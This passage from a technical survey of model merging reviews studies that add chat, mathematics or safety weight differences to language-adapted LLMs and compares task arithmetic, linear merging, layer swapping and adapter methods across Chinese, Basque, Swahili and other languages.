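| Language training and fine-tuning | 0 | 7.58 | 100% | 100% | 1.7% |
| Language training and fine-tuning | 0.5 | 7.89 | 100% | 100% | 0.4% |
| Language training and fine-tuning | 1 | 7.86 | 66.3% | 48.1% | 0.6% |

The fine-tuned recipient always answered in Chinese until it got the full difference, so the difference must contain a preference for English as well as an ability to carry out requests. The recipient with only language training got all its chat ability from the difference. Halving the difference restored its Chinese replies but cut its quality score from 7.07 to 4.61 and raised the share of unsafe replies to insults from 2.5% to 47.5%. The fine-tuned recipient could already carry out requests in Chinese, so half the difference was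 enough, and it scored slightly higher with half than with all of it.

The reply's language may be so sensitive to λ because a model usually continues in the language it starts in, so a small change in the scores of the first few tokens can change the whole reply. *Language Confusion Gate* (2025) offers some support for this. At points where Qwen3-8B was at risk of switching to the wrong language, the paper found a token from the right language among the model's three likeliest choices 99.29% of the time. The model could still produce the right language but scored it slightly too low. The paper's remedy is to block tokens from unwanted languages during generation, without changing the weights.

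The language of the replies also depends on which model receives the difference. With the same difference added, one adapted model answered 62.6% of safety prompts in Chinese, while the other, Chinese-LLaMA, did so for only 20.9%. Both models used English more often for safety prompts than for ordinary questions, perhaps because Llama 2 Chat had learned its refusals as stock English phrases. For example, when a user asked in Chinese how to obtain drugs, the Traditional Chinese model with only the difference added refused in English. Chinese-LLaMA's unsafe rate of 0.7% is hard to interpret because nearly four-fifths of the replies behind it were not in Chinese.

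Adding a chat difference can also make a model write worse in the new language, even if it doesn't switch to another one. Sarasua, Corral and Saralegi (*DIPLomA*, 2025) added the chat difference from Llama 3.1 8B to a version with continued pretraining in Basque. A professional translator judged the Basque correct and natural in 79 of 100 replies with λ = 1, and in 88 with λ = 0.6. But λ = 1 was best for following instructions, so choosing λ is a compromise even when the model always answers in the right language.

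A merged model can also reason in the donor's language before it answers. In *CantoneseLLM v2*, Cheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining two Qwen3 models on 784 million tokens related to Cantonese and Hong Kong, then added chat differences. The merged 8B model scored 3.2% higher, in relative terms, than Alibaba's own chat model on a test of Cantonese and Hong Kong knowledge. On a sample maths problem, though, it reasoned in Simplified Chinese, as the donor did, while the larger merged model began in Cantonese and drifted into wording typical of Mandarin. Both got the right answer, so checking only their answers would not have revealed the problem. Cheng and colleagues had to use reinforcement learning that rewarded Cantonese to correct it.

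### Other languages and vocabularies

A model given chat ability this way can reply in its new language instead of English. When Huang and colleagues added the Llama 2 chat difference to a 7B model with continued pretraining in Korean, it answered all the quality questions in Korean and scored 6.08, compared with 4.15 for a fine-tuned Korean version. They also tried differences from two chat models that other groups had made from Llama 2. The Traditional Chinese model scored 7.28 with the difference from Xwin and 6.85 with the one from Tülu 2, close to its 7.03 with the difference from Meta's own chat model.

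*No Resource, No Benchmarks, No Problem?* (2026) applies the same method to programming languages so rare that models have seen almost no code in them. After further pretraining on the available code, adding the chat difference raised the share of problems the models solved on the first attempt by 12% on average.

Breeze's developers built it by continuing to pretrain the base model Mistral 7B in Traditional Chinese. They also changed the size of the vocabulary, so Breeze's embedding table and output matrix differ in size from Mistral's. Huang and colleagues left both out of the chat difference and added half of the rest to Breeze. The resulting model scored 7.77, compared with 7.34 for Breeze-Instruct, the developers' own chat version.

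So a useful part of chat ability can transfer without any change to the embedding table or output matrix. The test doesn't show how much chat ability was lost by leaving out those changes, because Huang and colleagues also changed λ and couldn't run the full addition for comparison. The omission may matter more when a chat format uses special tokens to mark whose turn it is, since a base model may have had little training on those tokens.

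Developers can avoid the mismatch by keeping the original vocabulary. Sarasua and colleagues did this for Basque, so they could add every part of the chat difference, including the embeddings. In *Enemray*, Ahmed (2026) kept the vocabulary too, and froze the embeddings and output matrix while training Google's Gemma 4 E4B on Hassaniya, the Arabic variety spoken in Mauritania. Ahmed then added 0.7 times the language difference to Google's chat model, without testing other values. However, the original vocabulary may split words in the new language into many tokens, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run.

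### Basque, Galician, Catalan and Spanish

Valero, Ribalta i Albado and colleagues (2026), in *Merge and Conquer*, applied the idea to newer models and four languages. They trained separate copies of the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Qwen3 14B, each on about 3.5 billion tokens of Basque, Galician, Catalan or Spanish, with some English to limit forgetting. Then they merged each copy with the chat model from the same family.

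They describe this as adding a language to a chat model, while Huang and colleagues add chat ability to a language-adapted model. At full strength the two are the same, since both give

θ_base + τ_language + τ_chat

The choice matters only when one of the differences has a smaller coefficient. Valero and colleagues compared this kind of addition, which they call task arithmetic, with linear merging, a weighted average of the models. As in the earlier four-parameter example, averaging weakens at least one of the two changes because its coefficients can't add up to more than 1, a limit that task arithmetic doesn't have.

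Linear merging generally improved knowledge and translation in the target language, with the largest gains in Basque. Qwen3 8B's average on Basque multiple-choice tests rose from 44.06 to 55.81. Its score for translation into Basque rose from 3.51 to 9.39 on BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with reference translations. In Spanish, which the chat model already handled well, the multiple-choice score rose by less than two points and the translation score by less than one.

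Instruction following often got worse. Valero and colleagues measured it with IFEval, whose instructions are easy for a program to check, such as including a certain keyword or avoiding commas.

| IFEval accuracy (%) | Basque | Galician | Catalan | Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | 40.22 | 58.66 | 52.03 | 63.83 |
| Linear merging | 39.98 | 47.86 | 46.96 | 50.08 |
| Task arithmetic | 50.73 | 35.04 | 42.10 | 54.59 |
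| Qwen3 8B chat model | 54.05 | 75.97 | 74.59 | 80.66 |
| Linear merging | 43.38 | 63.06 | 59.45 | 66.83 |
| Task arithmetic | 55.92 | 76.21 | 77.69 | 81.04 |

For Qwen3 8B, linear merging lost 11 to 15 points while task arithmetic lost none, as would be expected if averaging had weakened the chat difference too much. Task arithmetic also translated better than linear merging into Basque, Galician and Catalan, but it scored slightly below the original chat model on multiple-choice tests in Catalan and Spanish.

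The results for Llama 3.1 don't fit this explanation. Task arithmetic improved instruction following in Basque by 10 points but lowered it in Galician by 24, even with the same chat difference and a similar amount of language training. Valero and colleagues conclude that no method is best everywhere and that developers have to test each combination of model and language. They also left out instructions about which language to reply in, so the problem that Huang and colleagues found may not show up in these scores.

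Valero and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B tended to follow instructions less well as they raised the coefficient that sets the strength of the language change. With task arithmetic, the model rapidly collapsed once the coefficient reached about 1.5, while linear merging led to a smoother decline. Values from 0.5 to just under 1 usually worked well. *A Data-Efficient Path to Multilingual LLMs*, by Zhou, Li and colleagues, describes the same trade-off between protecting a model's original abilities and improving its new language.

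Breadcrumbs is a merging method that discards the smallest and largest parameter changes before adding the rest. With Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 63.89 on the Catalan multiple-choice tests, almost the same as linear merging's 63.99, but its Catalan translation score was 0.42, compared with 32.92 for linear merging. Its Galician translation score was 0.19. With Qwen3 8B, its translation scores for Basque and Catalan were also below 1. A merged model can therefore do well on multiple-choice tests without being able to write usable text, so multiple-choice results alone are poor evidence that a transfer has worked.

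Valero and colleagues also combined all four languages in one model, with a coefficient of 0.25 for each. The combined Qwen3 14B model scored 56.37 on the Basque multiple-choice tests, compared with 52.09 for the original chat model and 63.26 for the merge with Basque alone. The combined model improved in every language, but generally less than the single-language merges.

### Compared with joint training

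The main alternative for Basque is to train the language and the chat ability together. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) compared 18 versions of Llama 3.1 8B and found that starting from the chat model worked better than starting from the base model. They trained it on Basque text mixed with requests and answers that the chat model had generated, in English, Basque or both. The requests and answers help the model keep its chat ability while it learns Basque.

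Their evaluation was unusually thorough, with about 1,680 Basque speakers making 12,890 comparisons. It also showed a weakness of automatic tests. Including the requests and answers in training barely changed benchmark scores, but raised the ratings from human comparisons by nearly 100 points, on a scale where the original chat model had 722 and the best 8B models 1,050.

Valero and colleagues compared their merges with the best Basque model that Sainz and colleagues had released:

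| Llama 3.1 8B | Basque multiple-choice tests | Translation into Basque (BLEU) | Instruction following in Basque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 49.29 | 7.18 | 40.22 |
| Joint training | 61.75 | 15.03 | 46.82 |
| Linear merging | 58.36 | 12.27 | 39.98 |
| Task arithmetic | 61.48 | 13.62 | 50.73 |

Joint training beat linear merging in every column. It matched task arithmetic on knowledge, but was slightly better at translation and worse at following instructions. Linear merging did less damage than joint training to performance in other languages. On the Galician multiple-choice tests, for example, the original chat model scored 60.11, the jointly trained model 58.13 and the linear merge 61.41.

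Merging also lets the same Basque difference be added to a better chat model later released from the same base, whereas joint training would have to start again. This advantage is lost when the base model changes, unless the difference also transfers between versions.

Basque speakers did not directly compare merging with joint training in any of these studies. The closest evidence comes from Sarasua and colleagues, who had native speakers judge replies to 100 Basque requests.

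| | Correct replies | Replies in good Basque |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B chat model | 15 | 37 |
| Chat model fine-tuned on translated requests | 45 | 58 |
| Basque-adapted model fine-tuned on translated requests | 42 | 76 |
| Basque-adapted model + chat difference | 69 | 79 |

Adding the chat difference was clearly better than fine-tuning on 261,000 translated examples. But neither fine-tuned model followed the strongest alternative, the joint recipe, which trains the chat model on a large amount of ordinary Basque text as well as requests. Both used a common substitute that needs less training.

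Accuracy also rose in two other languages, from 11% to 73% in Welsh and from 12% to 61% in Swahili, with GPT-4o judging the answers to machine-translated requests. Smaller models had much lower accuracy. According to GPT-4o, the Basque version with the chat difference answered 72% of requests correctly at 8B, 40% at 3B and 9% at 1B.

The text used for language training also affected how well the chat difference worked. In the main Basque experiment, a fifth of the training text was English. When Sarasua and colleagues used only Basque text, the final model's accuracy on Basque requests changed little, from 72% to 70%, but its accuracy on English requests fell from 76% to 10%. The drop in English is surprising because the chat difference came from a mostly English chat model. Chat ability in a language evidently also depends on the recipient's knowledge of that language, and adding the difference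 can't replace what the recipient has forgotten.

### Combining a language expert with a chat model

Developers can combine fine-tuning and merging for languages with little text. *BYOL* (Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2026) did this for Māori and Chichewa, which is widely spoken in Malawi. The team started from Google's Gemma 3 base models and collected about 433 million tokens for Chichewa and 745 million for Māori. Each collection was equal parts text in the language, English text, and English text machine-translated into the language. A large language model had rewritten this material to remove errors and make it clearer.

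After continued pretraining, they fine-tuned each model on requests and answers in English and the new language. This produced a language expert that could already chat, which they merged with Google's general chat model:

θ_new = θ_base + α(θ_chat − θ_base) + β(θ_expert − θ_base)

They tested different mixtures with α + β = 1. For the 4B Chichewa model, the average on Chichewa tests rose from 36.91 at β = 0 (Google's unchanged chat model) to a peak of 51.73 at β = 0.7. English scores were highest at β = 0.3 and declined at higher values. The average over both languages was highest at β = 0.6, so the final Chichewa model has only 0.4 of Google's chat difference. As with Chinese-Alpaca, a smaller share of the chat difference can be enough because the other model has already learned to chat in the language.

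| Average score | Chichewa | Māori |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B chat model | 36.9 | 37.0 |
| BYOL 4B | 50.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 3 12B chat model | 44.5 | 42.8 |
| BYOL 12B | 55.5 | 52.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B chat model | 49.9 | 45.5 |

The 4B models scored higher than Google's 27B chat model in both languages. But most of the tests were machine-translated, and the 4B models had trained partly on machine-translated text, which may have made these tests easier for them. On a professionally translated general-knowledge test, the 4B Chichewa model scored 53.62, compared with 45.36 for Google's chat model of the same size and 62.64 for the 27B model.

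Most of the gain in Chichewa came from training the expert, and merging mainly restored what that training had damaged. The unmerged 4B expert had become worse in many other languages, and the merge recovered nearly all of this loss while keeping the improvement in Chichewa. It also recovered much of the original behaviour on toxic language. On ToxiGen, where higher scores are better, Google's 4B chat model scored 81.49, the Chichewa expert 42.45 and the merged model 77.55. Zamir and colleagues tested toxicity and bias only in English, and they warn that merging is unlikely to guarantee safe behaviour in other languages.

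## Separating language changes from ability changes

The chat difference that Huang and colleagues added to their Chinese models contained a preference for English as well as the ability to chat, and halving it weakened both. A more useful method would separate the parts of a difference and add only the ability.

Write τ(L, A) for the weight difference that comes from training ability A with examples in language L. The hypothesis is that

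τ(L, A) ≈ τ_L + τ_A

where τ_L depends only on the language and τ_A only on the ability. A developer with no mathematics examples in Swahili could then get τ_A from English mathematics and τ_L from general Swahili text, and add both to the base model. (English mathematics also brings a τ_English, but this should be small if the base model already handles English well.) A weaker version requires only that the sum behaves like a model trained on Swahili mathematics, even if its parameters are different. Most experiments test the weaker version.

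Researchers have tried to separate language changes from ability changes in four ways. One method assigns some layers to the language and the rest to the ability, and another uses a mask to divide individual parameters in the same way. A third uses separate training runs for language text and ability examples, as in the chat experiments, so that each difference mostly concerns one of them. The fourth subtracts a known difference from a mixed one, as in the analogy between Amazon and Yelp reviews.

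*Adapting Multilingual Models to Code-Mixed Tasks via Model Merging* (2025) separates language and task training into stages, for text that mixes two languages. It continues pretraining on mixed text, adds a multiple of the resulting difference to the original model, and only then fine-tunes the sum on the task. Because the task training comes last, it can adjust to the language change, so this method doesn't need the language and task changes to be independent. Layer swapping relies much more on their independence because it combines two finished models without further training.

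### Layer swapping

In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) wanted to improve Llama 3.1 8B at mathematics in Swahili, Telugu, Bengali and Japanese without any mathematics examples in those languages. They fine-tuned the base model on 30,000 to 40,000 English word problems to make a mathematics expert. They also fine-tuned the same base model on a similar number of general examples in each language, such as translation and question answering, to make a language expert for each. They kept the three best versions of each expert.

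They then located each expert's changes by counting, in each matrix, the rows whose average change exceeded a small threshold. The language experts had changed most in their attention matrices, especially in the first two or so and last two or so of the model's 32 layers. Their other matrices, the feed-forward ones, hardly changed except in the last few layers. In the mathematics experts, the first 16 layers stayed largely the same, and both kinds of matrix changed in the last 16.

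Bandarkar and colleagues next tested which of the mathematics changes mattered. They first undid the smallest ones, but the experts needed 70% to 80% of their parameters updated to keep their full improvement. Then they undid every change in the first five and last two layers, and the experts performed as well as before. The language changes could therefore go in those layers.

The merged model takes its first few and last few layers from the language expert and its middle layers from the mathematics expert. Its embedding table and output matrix are averages of the two experts' versions. The method can also average one or two layers at each boundary to smooth the transition, but this brought no measurable benefit. Any choice of three to five first layers and up to two last layers from the language expert worked about equally well.

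A layer copied from the language expert is the base layer plus the language change, so layer swapping is a form of addition with a mask:

θ_new = θ_base + m⊙τ_language + (1 − m)⊙τ_mathematics

Here ⊙ multiplies entry by entry, and m is a list with one number per parameter. Its entries are 1 in the outer layers, 0 in the middle layers and ½ wherever the method averages. Setting m to ½ everywhere gives the ordinary average of the two experts. In the earlier four-parameter example, with the chat change in place of the mathematics change, setting m to 1 for parameters 2 and 4 and to 0 for the others gives (1.2, 2.6, −1.5, 0.4). This loses only the 0.1 that language training added to parameter 3.

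With a mask of zeros and ones, no parameter receives both changes. The changes can still interact because each layer's output is the next layer's input, which is the same problem as in the earlier w₁·w₂ example.

Bandarkar and colleagues tested the models on MGSM, a set of 250 school mathematics problems translated by hand. The figures for experts are averages over three versions, and those for merged models are averages over the nine possible pairs.

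| MGSM accuracy (%) | Swahili | Telugu | Bengali | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 24.8 | 12.0 | 29.2 | 33.6 |
| Language expert | 24.7 | 20.0 | 33.5 | 35.9 |
| Mathematics expert | 29.5 | 20.1 | 38.3 | 42.7 |
| Average of the two experts | 29.3 | 20.9 | 36.8 | 38.7 |
| Layer swapping, default settings | 32.4 | 22.7 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Layer swapping, best settings | 32.8 | 23.0 | 38.7 | 40.1 |

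In Swahili, swapping beat the mathematics expert by 2.9 points, or about seven problems. It did not clearly beat training one model on both datasets together, which scored 32.1, because the difference of 0.3 points is less than one problem. Bandarkar and colleagues emphasise that the best swapped model reached 36.4 with the default settings, compared with 32.8 for the best jointly trained one, but the first is the best of nine pairs and the second is the best of three runs. The worst swapped model scored 29.6, and the worst jointly trained one scored 31.6.

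The method failed in Japanese, where the swapped models scored 4.2 points below the mathematics expert, and 2.6 points below it even with the best settings. Bandarkar and colleagues point out that their Japanese experts were weak and that the base model was already fairly good at Japanese mathematics. English mathematics training alone had also raised the Japanese score by 9.1 points, so the language expert's layers had less room to improve the score and more room to lower it.

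### Freezing layers instead of swapping them

If mathematics belongs in the middle layers and language in the outer ones, training all the layers of both experts and then discarding half the changes seems wasteful. The 2024 paper predicted that freezing the unwanted layers from the start could only improve accuracy. Bandarkar and Peng tested this prediction in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs* (2025), using four models that already followed instructions: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Falcon 3 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. They used up to 80,000 examples for mathematics and for each of three languages.

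One of their methods trained both sets of parameters in a single run. It took one step on mathematics examples, changing only the parameters reserved for mathematics, then one step on language examples, changing only the rest, and so on. The averages over four models and three languages (Swahili, Bengali and Telugu) were:

| | MGSM accuracy |
|---|---|
| Starting models | 19.0% |
| Mathematics training only | 19.6% |
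| Language training only | 20.3% |
| One run on mixed data, all parameters | 20.4% |
| Two experts with unwanted parameters frozen, then swapped | 20.4% |
| One run, alternating between separate parameters | 21.0% |
| Two fully trained experts, then swapped | 21.5% |

Layer swapping again outperformed data mixing, this time on several models. The differences are small, partly because these models had already been trained on a lot of mathematics, but Bandarkar and Peng found them statistically significant overall.

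Freezing, however, made swapping worse. Bandarkar and Peng investigated this using English mathematics, where the starting models' average score was 78.4% and full training raised it to 80.1%. Resetting the parameters reserved for language after full training gave 79.8% to 80.0%, depending on how they drew the boundary, while freezing those parameters from the start gave 79.4% to 79.8%. Resetting the middle layers after training instead lowered the score to 78.9%.

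The follow-up therefore supports part of the first conclusion and corrects another. Most of the improvement in mathematics remains in the middle layers after training. But those layers learn slightly better when the outer layers are trained too, even if the outer changes are later discarded, so where an ability ends up is not a reliable guide to which parameters should be trained.

Another of their findings fits the hypothesis well. Each expert's score in its own specialty predicted the merged model's quality better than its score on mathematics in the target language did. The language expert's specialty was measured by general reading tests, and the mathematics expert's by mathematics in English.

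The fine-tuning in both papers was fairly short. Bandarkar and colleagues warn that experts might no longer recombine if longer training moved them further apart. When Bandarkar and Peng used continued pretraining in Bengali with Qwen2.5, the general pattern was similar, but each kind of training damaged the other ability more. They ran this experiment only twice.

### One ability in six languages

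A larger experiment kept the ability the same and varied only the language. Most open reasoning models work through a problem in English, even when the user writes in another language. In *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026) set out to train models that reason in the user's language. They machine-translated about 500,000 English examples of long reasoning, mostly mathematics and code, into French, German, Spanish, Chinese and Swahili. They then fine-tuned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B-Base for each of the six languages, using roughly 10 billion tokens per language.

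If the hypothesis is right, the weight differences of the six copies should have a large part in common, since all six learned from the same examples. Lasbordes and colleagues compared the differences layer by layer and found that the cosine similarity between languages was low in the first and last layers but about 0.6 from layer 13 to layer 22 (of 36, counting from 0). If each difference is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to its language, a similarity of 0.6 means that the specific part is about 0.8 times as long as the shared one. So even in the middle layers, much of the difference depends on the training language.

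They then replaced layers 13 to 22 of each model with the English model's layers. For comparison, they trained versions that read and answered in the user's language but reasoned in English. The figures are averages over tests of mathematics, science, general knowledge and code in each language.

| | Reasoning in the user's language | After the swap | Trained to reason in English |
|---|---|---|---|
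| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The swap closed most of the gap in the European languages, 60% of it in Swahili and 27% in Chinese. The swapped models still reasoned in the user's language. They also did at least as well as before on a commonsense test with many culturally specific questions, so the English layers brought no obvious English bias.

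The Swahili result is strong evidence for the hypothesis. The English model scored only 38.0 on the Swahili tests on its own, so its reasoning ability was of little use there. Yet its ten middle layers improved a Swahili model that already scored much higher.

Moving the boundaries showed which layers control the language of the reasoning. The French model still reasoned in French with ten English layers taken from anywhere up to layer 22, but switched to English when the range went further. The Chinese model was more sensitive. With layers 13 to 22, about 60% of its reasoning texts switched to English partway through, so Lasbordes and colleagues had to stop at layer 20.

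Middle layers from the German or Chinese model did not improve the French model, so the benefit came from something particular to the English model and not from mixing layers in general. Lasbordes and colleagues suggest that English training makes better use of internal representations that pretraining had already aligned with English. But the examples in every other language were machine-translated, and the cleaner English data could also have produced better middle layers.

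### Masks and adapters

Choosing individual parameters allows a finer separation than choosing layers. Bandarkar and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Ansell and colleagues (2022), that makes sparse modules for languages and tasks. It fine-tunes a model once to find the parameters that change most, then returns to the base model and trains only those parameters. As a result, a language module and a task module overlap in few parameters when added together. The second round of training is important because when Bandarkar and colleagues tried to make their mathematics experts sparse without retraining, they could discard only a small part of the change.

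In *DeltaMerge-LowRes*, Ha Xuan, Le and Tran-Truong (2026) compared several ways of combining the same language and task differences. They used two older multilingual models (XLM-R and mT5) and four African languages (Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic). The language difference came from continued pretraining on unlabelled text, so it is closer to a pure language change than a difference learned from instructions and answers. The task difference came from 256 labelled examples in English. Both were LoRA adapters, which they multiplied out into full weight differences before combining them.

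Besides plain addition, they tried three rules:

- The activation-guided rule gives each layer its own two coefficients, which sum to 1. It sets them by measuring how much each difference shifts the layer's activations on 50 unlabelled sentences.
- The sparse rule keeps only the 20% of parameters where the two changes are largest in total.
- Cross-axis TIES, adapted from a merging method called TIES, keeps the largest 20% of each difference separately. Where the two have opposite signs, it keeps only the larger.

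They evaluated 158 combinations of language, task, method and training run. The averages, all on 100-point scales, were:

| | News topics | Finding names | Answering questions | Summarising |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task difference only | 52.9 | 66.5 | 19.7 | 13.8 |
| Addition | 52.6 | 66.6 | 21.3 | 12.6 |
| Activation-guided | 50.0 | 56.2 | 20.6 | not tested |
| Sparse | 52.3 | 66.1 | 21.4 | 15.7 |
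| Cross-axis TIES | 52.1 | 66.0 | 22.1 | 18.6 |

The activation-guided rule lowered the main scores for classifying news and finding names, the latter by 10 points. The other rules barely changed these scores. With the sparse and TIES rules, the models found about 3 percentage points more of the names but were wrong more often. The sparse rule also made the news classifier's confidence match its accuracy more closely.

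The gains were largest in summarising, where the model has to write in the language. In Amharic, the English task difference alone scored 2.1, and cross-axis TIES raised this to 11.6, which is still very low. Yoruba was an exception, as plain addition lowered its score from 18.9 to 10.6 and TIES brought it back only to 17.8. Yoruba had the least text for language training, about 5 million tokens compared with 25 million for Swahili, so its language difference was probably the noisiest.

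These results are less certain than they appear in the table. For summarising, the first two rows come from a single training run, while the sparse and TIES rows come from three. The gain in question answering is smaller than the uncertainty of an individual test. Overall, TIES beat the task difference alone in only 14 of 31 matched comparisons, and its higher average comes mainly from summarising. Ha Xuan and colleagues did not compare any of the rules with ordinary fine-tuning.

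The paper interprets a disagreement in sign as a conflict between the changes needed for the language and those needed for the task, but acknowledges that its experiments can't test this. TIES also adds much less of each difference than plain addition does, so a simpler explanation is that the original differences were too large. Scaling both differences down without a mask would help distinguish the two explanations.

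Developers can also train language and ability in separate modules from the start. In a framework called MAD-X, they freeze a multilingual model and insert small trainable layers, also called adapters, which unlike LoRA adapters stay in the model as extra layers. They train a language adapter for each language on ordinary text in that language. Then they freeze the English adapter and train a task adapter on top of it with English examples. To perform the task in Spanish, they replace the English adapter with the Spanish one and keep the task adapter.

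Klimaszewski, Andruszkiewicz and Birch (2024), in *No Train but Gain*, asked what to do when no adapter exists for the target language. They combined the English adapter with one for a related language:

θ_new = θ_start + λτ_English + (1 − λ)τ_related

where θ_start is the adapter's initial parameters. For Spanish, the related language was French. With XLM-R, the combination improved on the better of its two components by up to 3.1 points for finding names and 1.1 for answering questions. The gains were usually smaller when an adapter for the target language already existed, unless it had been trained on very little text.

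Their measurements suggest that changes for different languages overlap more than changes for different tasks. The lowest cosine similarity between language adapters was 0.19, and nearly all were above 0.2, compared with 0.01 to 0.03 for most of the task differences that Ilharco and colleagues measured. Applying TIES to the language adapters lowered the average score for finding names from 60.5 to 52.9 when it kept the largest 20% of each change, and to 57.6 when it kept 80%. Two related languages need many of the same changes, so a rule designed to remove overlap also removed useful information. This doesn't contradict the summarising results, where TIES combined a language with a task, but a merging rule that suits one kind of pair may harm another.

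### Subtracting instruction following

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic*, try to separate a task skill from the general ability to follow instructions. This is a different split from the one between language and ability, but the same method could apply to both. They start with a base model, an instruction-following version of it, and a specialist fine-tuned from that version. There are then two differences from the base:

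τ_instruction = θ_instruction − θ_base

τ_mixed = θ_specialist − θ_base

Subtracting τ_instruction from τ_mixed leaves θ_specialist − θ_instruction, the change from specialist training. Chen and colleagues argue that this change still contains some instruction following, because specialist training examples are also requests and answers. To reduce that part, they calculate the cosine similarity between τ_instruction and τ_mixed in each layer and shrink the specialist change most where the similarity is highest. In the simplest version, the layers receive evenly spaced weights, from nearly 0 for the layer with the highest similarity to 1 for the layer with the lowest.

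However, the similarity depends heavily on the size of the specialist change. τ_mixed is τ_instruction plus that change, so the two must be similar wherever the change is small. If the specialist change is orthogonal to τ_instruction and r times as long, the cosine is exactly 1/√(1 + r²). A layer's cosine then falls below 0.95 only if r is more than about a third. So the method may mostly favour the layers that specialist training changed most, which don't necessarily contain the task skill.

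Chen and colleagues combined mathematics and code specialists, using GSM8K for mathematics and HumanEval, a set of programming problems, for code:

| | λ | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, plain addition | 0.5 | 83.5% | 64.6% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer-aware | 0.5 | 84.6% | 65.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, plain addition | 1 | 72.5% | 57.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer-aware | 1 | 83.2% | 62.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, plain addition | 0.5 | 66.6% | 34.2% |
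| Llama 3 8B, layer-aware | 0.5 | 74.9% | 24.4% |

The layer-aware method's seemingly large advantage in Gemma at λ = 1 could come mostly from adding less of the parameter difference. Its evenly spaced weights average about one half, so at λ = 1 it adds roughly as much as plain addition does at λ = 0.5, and plain addition at that setting scored slightly higher on both tests. When both methods used λ = 0.5, the layer-aware method led by about one point on each test. In Llama 3, it raised the mathematics score by 8 points but lowered the code score by 10, so it had evidently shrunk something important for code.

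### Whether the size of a change shows its function

Several of these methods assume that the parameters or layers that change most during training matter most. The mathematics experts of Bandarkar and colleagues are a counterexample. In one of them, 41% of the rows in the last layer's query matrix (part of attention) passed the threshold for a notable change, compared with at most about 3% in any layer below the top three. Yet undoing all the changes in the last two layers did no harm. The last layers are close to the output, so training may change them a lot just to adjust the wording and format of answers.

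*Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety* (Shin and Hwang, 2026) tests this more directly by letting the size of the parameter changes decide which layers to swap. Shin and Hwang combined language experts with a safety expert trained in English to refuse harmful requests. For each layer, they divided the length of each expert's change by the length of the base model's parameters, then calculated this ratio's share of the expert's total across all layers. The merged model took the layer from the expert with the larger share, or averaged the two if the shares were nearly equal. A second version made this choice separately for attention and feed-forward matrices.

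Choosing layers by size was hardly better for general ability than using a fixed choice of layers. On tests of general knowledge, reading and mathematics, the first version of the size rule won 11 comparisons against the fixed choice, lost 10 and tied one. The second won 13, lost 7 and tied two. On safety, the two versions won 14 and 13 of 20 comparisons. Size therefore carries some information, especially at the level of separate matrices.

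The direction of a change seems to be more informative than its size. In the six-language experiment, the changes were about equally large throughout the model, so size alone would not have picked out the middle layers. Those layers stood out because training in different languages had moved them in similar directions. Even then, Lasbordes and colleagues had to try several ranges of layers to find where the language of the reasoning switched.

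### Models pretrained on many languages

Bandarkar and colleagues explain why layer swapping works by how models trained mostly on English process other languages. Earlier research suggests that the first layers of these models convert the input into representations close to English, the middle layers work with these representations, and the last layers convert the result back. A model pretrained evenly on many languages might not work this way, and they left open whether layer swapping would fail in such a model.

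The evidence since then is thin. The follow-up included Aya Expanse, which was designed to be multilingual, and Qwen2.5, which is strong in English and Chinese. But Bandarkar and Peng report their main results only as averages over all four models. None of the four officially supports Bengali, Swahili or Telugu, so the experiment tested Aya in languages it was weak in, rather than the ones it was built for.

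Qwen3 seems to have a split too, but in a different place from Llama. For their fixed swaps, Shin and Hwang took the first eight and last four layers from the language expert in Llama 3.1, but the first four and last eight in Qwen3. They also found that the contrast between language changes in the outer layers and safety changes in the middle was less clear in Qwen3, and also in Llama for Bengali and Swahili. Lasbordes and colleagues got the smallest improvement in Chinese, although Qwen models are usually strong in it. They attribute this to the distance between Chinese and English, which would mean that the middle layers are still biased towards English.

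Repeating the French experiment on the smaller SmolLM3 3B gave consistent results, so the method isn't specific to one model family. A more decisive test would swap layers in a model like Aya, using several languages it already handles about equally well.

### Whether language and ability are ever independent

The scores from the first layer-swapping experiment allow a rough check of whether language and mathematics training have independent effects. If they do, their gains should add up. In Telugu, language training alone raised the mathematics score by 8.0 points and English mathematics training alone raised it by 8.1, but the swapped models gained only 10.7. The two kinds of training probably fixed some of the same weaknesses. In Swahili, language training alone gained nothing and mathematics training alone gained 4.7 points, but together they gained 7.6, so the language changes became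 useful only once the model was better at mathematics. Accuracy gains don't have to add up exactly, and swapping discards part of each change, but a combined gain below the sum in Telugu and above it in Swahili is hard to reconcile with full independence.

The training data also mixes language with ability. A "language expert" trained on translation and question answering learns those abilities as well as the language, and a mathematics expert trained in English is also trained on a lot of English text. In Bandarkar and Peng's experiment, language data that contained no mathematics improved mathematics scores more than the mathematics data did.

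The same task also produces different changes in different languages. *Improving Training Efficiency and Reducing Maintenance Costs via Language Specific Model Merging* (2026) compared LoRA differences from training on the same task in different languages. The similarities were fairly low, even between English and German, although the researchers had expected the differences to be similar. The similarity of 0.6 in the six-language experiment was higher, but it applied only to the middle layers and followed much longer training on translations of the same examples.

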